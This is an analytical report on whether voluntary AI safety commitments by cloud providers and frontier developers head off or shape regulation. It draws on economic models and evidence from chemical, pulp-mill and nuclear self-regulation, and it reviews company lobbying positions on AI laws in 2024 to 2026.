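| White House commitments, 2023 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Nobody | Nothing |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Google | An internal team, outside assessors and a board committee | Nothing specified |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Microsoft | National authorities, for standards they set or recognise; outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Nothing specified, apart from any penalties in national law |

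The three large cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all signed voluntary safety commitments in 2023 and again at the Seoul summit in 2024. In the autumn of 2026, Google and Microsoft each signed one of two pledges, and Amazon signed neither. Amazon may have seen less reason to sign promises aimed at frontier developers while it was winding down most of its own models. But it still sells some of the world's most capable models on Bedrock, and neither pledge covers that business.

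### Which promises last

The promises that companies kept in 2023 and 2024 tended to take little money or effort, and many also made a product easier to sell or a company easier to defend. Companies were also more likely to keep promises they could fulfill with a single act, such as joining a forum or publishing a document. They have a worse record on promises that might force them to delay a launch. Few companies showed that their safety teams had real power, and four leading developers have since loosened their promises to pause.

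Precise wording mainly helps outsiders notice broken promises, and it doesn't seem to have been enough to make companies keep them. The promise to set up rewards or contests for people who report flaws was among the clearest of the 30, and only four companies kept it. Twelve earned the mark for "advancing AI safety research", a promise that is hard to break because it could mean almost anything.

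Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to publish evidence as well, perhaps in a report six months after signing. Anthropic has come closest, with a web page that lists each of its promises alongside what it has done. Such a page proves little by itself, because the company is assessing its own work, but it gives critics specific claims to check. Any of the cloud providers could produce one at almost no cost.

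Nobody can yet tell how much an outside auditor affects whether companies keep voluntary promises. No one was assigned to check the 2023 commitments, so the study can't be used to compare audited and unaudited promises. The Joint Commitment could supply that evidence, but only for about a year, because Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire auditors from January 2028. Even before then, the promise to hire an auditor is hard to break because it has no deadline, and a signatory without an auditor next autumn can say it is still working on it.

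## Do companies exceed the law to head off stricter law, and does it work?

Companies sometimes exceed the law to head off a stricter one, and it can work for years. The best evidence comes from factories, whose owners cut pollution most where neighbours and campaigners could see it and make trouble. An industry programme without outside checks did no measurable good and may have done harm. Voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent AI legislation, but they shaped what the first laws require.

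### Just enough to avoid a fight

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a paper they published in final form in 2000, explain the tactic as a game in three stages:

1. The companies choose how far to clean up voluntarily, and cannot go back on it.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a legal minimum.
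3. The companies produce and sell.

To campaign for a stricter law, people have to learn about the problem, find one another, agree on what to demand, and pay for lobbying. They will therefore accept somewhat less than the law would give them if they can avoid that effort and expense. Companies also save their own lobbying costs, so they can afford to offer something.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the large cloud providers can test the models they host at any level Z from 0 to 10. Testing is worth 20Z − Z² to the public and costs the providers Z², both in millions of dollars. Level 5 would give the two sides the largest combined net benefit. If the providers volunteer nothing and the public campaigns for a law, the law ends up requiring level 4 and each side spends $4 million on lobbying. Each level the providers volunteer beforehand would raise the level a campaign produces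 by 0.25 levels.

| Public's cost of organising | Level the providers volunteer | Law | Public's net gain | Public's net gain if providers volunteered nothing | Providers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million or more | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $44 million | 1 | None | $19 million | $16 million | $1 million |
| $30 million | 2 | None | $36 million | $30 million | $4 million |
| $7 million | 4 | None | $64 million | $53 million | $16 million |
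| $2 million | 0 | Level 4 | $58 million | $58 million | $20 million |

If organising a campaign costs $30 million, a law at level 4 would be worth $64 million to the public, but only $30 million would be left after the campaign. The providers can prevent the campaign by testing at level 2, which costs them $4 million instead of $20 million. If organising costs $60 million, the public won't campaign whatever the providers do, so the providers do nothing.

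In the last row, organising is so cheap that the providers would have to test at about level 4.6 to prevent a campaign. That would cost them nearly $21 million, so they prefer to fight the campaign. Surprisingly, both sides end up worse off than when organising cost $7 million. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn governments against automatically paying for consumer groups to take part in making rules.

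Voluntary action also has a free-rider problem. Each provider would like to avoid a law while the others do the testing, so companies that act separately will head off fewer laws than companies that agree on a common level of testing. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should usually let an industry coordinate on pollution limits. AI developers have asked for similar freedom to coordinate.

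The legislature plays a larger part in the model in *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014), where a company improves only until lawmakers can no longer agree on any change to the law. Lobbying is a substitute for improvement in the model, so a company that can cheaply persuade lawmakers to leave it alone will improve less. Activists who make voters care about the issue also make lobbying more expensive, which leads the company to improve more.

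### When the public loses

In the table, voluntary testing by the providers never leaves the public worse off. But the public may get less testing than a law would have required, in which case its gain comes from not having to campaign for the law. Someone hurt by an attack that level 4 tests would have caught but level 2 tests missed doesn't share in that gain.

The result also depends on the companies keeping their word. Suppose the providers volunteer level 4, the campaigners stop campaigning, and the providers then cut their tests to level 1. If nobody notices, the public gets $19 million instead of the $53 million it could have had by fighting. Maxwell and colleagues are describing commitments that are hard to reverse, such as cleaner machinery. An AI company can quickly rewrite a safety policy, and four leading developers have already loosened their promises to pause.

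A voluntary measure could also weaken the campaign for a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues prove that the public gains, but they assume that each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. If voluntary measures made companies much more persuasive to lawmakers, the public might accept a poor voluntary measure because it could no longer win a good law.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials, the three groups that usually demand environmental rules. Even fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. This suggests that a joint pledge by all the leading AI developers would do more to dissuade lawmakers from strict regulation than a stricter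 policy at one of them. The effect may be weaker in politics, though, because abandoning a real campaign is harder than answering an experimenter's questions.

An industry that cannot prevent a law may still delay it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later economic model, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission favoured self-regulation of online privacy in 1998 and 1999 but found it insufficient in 2000, as Volden and Wiseman recount. Congress passed no general online privacy law in the following decade.

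### Chemicals that the public could count

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. The government first published the figures in June 1989, which made campaigning much easier because activists no longer had to find out for themselves who was polluting.

Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 of these chemicals that no regulation then limited. Releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. To test whether the threat of a law had contributed, they compared states. They used membership of two conservation groups to measure how easily people could organise. Factories in states with more members per head released less per dollar of goods shipped. They controlled for differences in income and population, and for the possibility that pollution itself affects who joins.

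In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases of the same 17 chemicals, which companies may have taken as a sign that rules would follow. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42 per cent over the next three years, compared with 22 per cent for the other chemicals on the list.

This fits the theory, but so do other explanations. Conservation group members also complain to newspapers, sue and choose what to buy, so the companies may have feared their neighbours more than their legislators. There are no figures from before 1987 to show how fast releases were already falling. The companies also acted after a law had forced them to publish their figures, and AI hosts have no comparable duty to report how customers misuse their models.

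### What the neighbours can smell

In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) asked managers of polluting factories why they did more than the law required. They studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all using the same basic technology, and held about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others.

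The mills released on average only 37 per cent of the water pollution that their permits allowed. Part of the gap was a safety margin to keep a breakdown from pushing a mill over its limit. But managers also talked about a "social licence", meaning the willingness of neighbours and the wider public to put up with the mill. One mill's managers said they wanted to pacify the community when they spent $13 million on odour control that no law required. Complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50.

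Mills with good reputations got some return on their spending. Greenpeace considered a campaign against one of them but moved on to an easier target after local people reacted with hostility. At another, environmental groups sided with the company in a dispute with the regulator over a polluted site, and the manager said their support saved millions of dollars.

Social pressure varied with the setting. One mill with an excellent record stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and several environmental groups. A mill with a poorer record, in the same American state and under the same laws, was the main employer in a small, remote town. The researchers could not measure social pressure, and they chose some of the mills for their reputations, so the evidence is limited to a careful set of case studies. Managers may also have preferred to describe themselves as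 good neighbours.

The same researchers later found that social pressure was weak among small trucking firms. Hardly anyone who breathes a truck's exhaust could name the truck's owner, because the exhaust mixes with that of other vehicles, whereas a mill is large, stays in one place and has its name on the gate.

Cloud providers resemble the mill in some ways and the truck in others. Microsoft is well known, and employees and newspapers pressed it until it cut off an Israeli military unit. But the victims of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used a model, let alone who hosted it. Gunningham and colleagues found that activists had the most success when people could detect the harm or when it turned up in things they bought. Dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching, became a scandal partly because traces of it were in nappies and coffee filters.

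### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people polled also didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful companies suffered for the faults of others.

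The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When researchers studied the programme in the late 1990s, the association had never expelled a member for not complying.

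King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using records from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's chemical releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for its size and line of business. By this measure, companies that joined polluted more than those that didn't. In the simplest comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that they found no benefit from membership.

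Dirty companies may have joined because they had the most to hide or the most to learn. A programme that attracts companies struggling with pollution will look bad even if it helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this problem by looking at a company's other plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may lead its owner to join, which also brings in the owner's plant in Louisiana for reasons unrelated to pollution there. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of membership's effect.

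Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier version of the study, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some of its calculations. The method also assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. But neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

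One likely reason is that membership itself relieved the pressure. A company could point to its membership when activists or regulators questioned it, and outsiders could not easily tell which members had done the work. King and Lenox also found that non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members did not, perhaps because campaigners had turned their attention to non-members.

Since 2002, Responsible Care members have had to satisfy an outside auditor that they have a working system for managing risks, whereas before they could grade themselves. The pollution records in both studies end before then, so they can't show whether certification helped. An auditor who checks a management system may also miss a plant that follows every procedure and still pollutes heavily, and the AI industry's ISO 42001 certificates have the same weakness.

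King and Lenox cite nuclear power as an example of self-regulation that worked. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were few companies and they hardly competed, so they had less reason to skimp on safety than AI companies do. Still, a regulator backed the nuclear companies' promises, unlike those of the chemical companies.

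### What AI companies ask lawmakers for

The safety toolkits that cloud providers sell could serve the same purpose as the chemical industry's badge. A provider can show a legislator its filters, rankings and testing tools, and argue that the industry is already handling the problem. If the legislator accepted the tools in place of a law, the worst dangers would remain mostly unaddressed, because the tools do little to stop AI from helping attackers.

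Microsoft sells these toolkits but is arguing for new legal duties. If the toolkits' main purpose were to head off stricter law, the companies that sell them should be arguing against such duties. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its president, Brad Smith, said that voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026) reports that Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 and to let the government halt releases it considers too dangerous.

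The plan would also cover hosts, which have almost no duties under today's laws on frontier models. Hosts that supply very large amounts of computing power, or special access to risky abilities, would have to find out who the customer is and who controls it, and watch for signs of serious misuse. Microsoft wants countries to agree on common minimum checks so that criminals can't simply move to a host in a country with looser rules.

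Other companies ask for less. In November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public proposals of five developers, not including Amazon. The table updates Microsoft's position with its December plan.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Outside checks | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | Federal law may replace state laws only if it is at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal |
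| Microsoft | The government | Compulsory government tests for the most advanced models | Wants a federal law |
| OpenAI | Takes no position | Government testing body; independent audits | State laws as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on replacing state laws |
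| Meta | Nobody; it rejects review before release | None mentioned | Cooperation between developers and the federal government |

Google's proposal is the closest to Responsible Care, although government supervision would be an important addition. Meta's position looks most like a plain attempt to avoid regulation. Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

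Companies risk little by proposing rules, so it would help to compare their proposals with what they tell lawmakers about particular bills. American lobbying disclosures are little help, because they list the bills a company discussed and what it spent, but not which side it took. Public letters are more useful. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required large developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut down their models. OpenAI had called for regulation in general, but argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

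A year later Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, which Newsom signed. In its 2026 agenda, OpenAI asks every state to require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reports, duties much like some of those it opposed in 2024. It may have changed its mind, or it may want to help write laws it can no longer prevent.

### Why Microsoft might want a law

Microsoft might hope that regulation will hurt its rivals more than itself. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects the company of "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Compliance costs are a heavier burden on small companies. For example, if checking customers cost every host $50 million a year, that would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a host that earns $100 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $500 million.

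The details of the plan only partly fit this explanation. Microsoft would limit government testing to the "true frontier" and exempt open models, to spare smaller developers rules they couldn't meet. A company trying to crush small developers would be unlikely to propose this. But exempting open models would also suit Microsoft, which lists many that it has never evaluated. The testing would fall mostly on developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are variously Microsoft's rivals, suppliers and investments.

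Companies also dislike following different rules in each state. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Smith has criticised the present patchwork. But a company that wanted only uniformity could have backed the US president's call for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, whereas Microsoft asks for tests that none of the three state laws requires.

Microsoft may simply be alarmed. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) quotes Smith's report, which describes a technology that nobody in the industry "controls or feels fully accountable to address". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said he wanted strong governance to stop companies from passing AI's risks on to everyone else. The company has asked for something similar since 2023, when it proposed licences for advanced models and for the data centres that train them, so its position predates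 the incidents of 2026.

The best evidence of alarm is Smith's written suggestion that lawmakers should consider limiting how much computing power private companies use at the very frontier. He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 such computing might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company like Microsoft. Microsoft sells computing power, so the suggestion would reduce its sales, and neither a wish to burden rivals nor a dislike of patchwork rules explains that. But he said "maybe" and was talking about a time several years away.

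Endicott's complaint that Microsoft doesn't follow its own proposals is partly fair. Microsoft still requires no registration form for most of the models it sells, though it could legally ask customers more questions. Its best defence is that customers would move to hosts that don't ask any. That is a good reason to want a law, but it also implies that the market won't produce these checks by itself.

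Smith may have all these motives at once: he may be frightened of AI, prefer one national law to fifty, and know that his company can afford the paperwork. Whichever motive is strongest, lawmakers need to watch what Microsoft says when Congress drafts a bill, because a company that wants only the credit for supporting regulation can endorse it in principle and then lobby to weaken each clause.

### From company policy to legal duty

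California made frontier safety frameworks compulsory for large developers just over two years after Anthropic published the first one. If the developers hoped voluntary frameworks would prevent legislation altogether, they gained only those two years without it.

Companies did better if they hoped to influence the law rather than prevent it. All three states let each developer write its own framework, and none sets a maximum level of risk or gives anyone the power to block a release. Voluntary effort has a similar effect in Maxwell and colleagues' model. If a campaign for regulation goes ahead anyway, the law adds less to what companies already do than it would have added if they had done nothing, although the total of voluntary and required effort is higher. Nobody can know whether California would have passed a stricter law without the voluntary frameworks. The veto of SB 1047 suggests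 that industry opposition and the governor's worry about driving the industry away also mattered.

A company that adopts safety practices early gains most when the law later requires them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had staff, tests and documents in place when California's duties began, while latecomers had to create theirs. An early adopter also gives legislators a working example, which makes it harder for the rest of the industry to claim that compliance is impossible.

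But a company that acts before the rules are set can do more than they end up requiring. Champion, an American paper company, spent about $1 billion on environmental technology from the late 1980s, partly because it expected strict rules. Gunningham and colleagues describe its mill in Canton, North Carolina, which received $330 million of the money. The mill cut its chlorinated pollution far below the level the government eventually required. By then the price of pulp had fallen, the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and in 1999 Champion sold it.

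Anthropic's promise to pause carried the same risk until the company dropped it, because no state had made its rivals promise the same.
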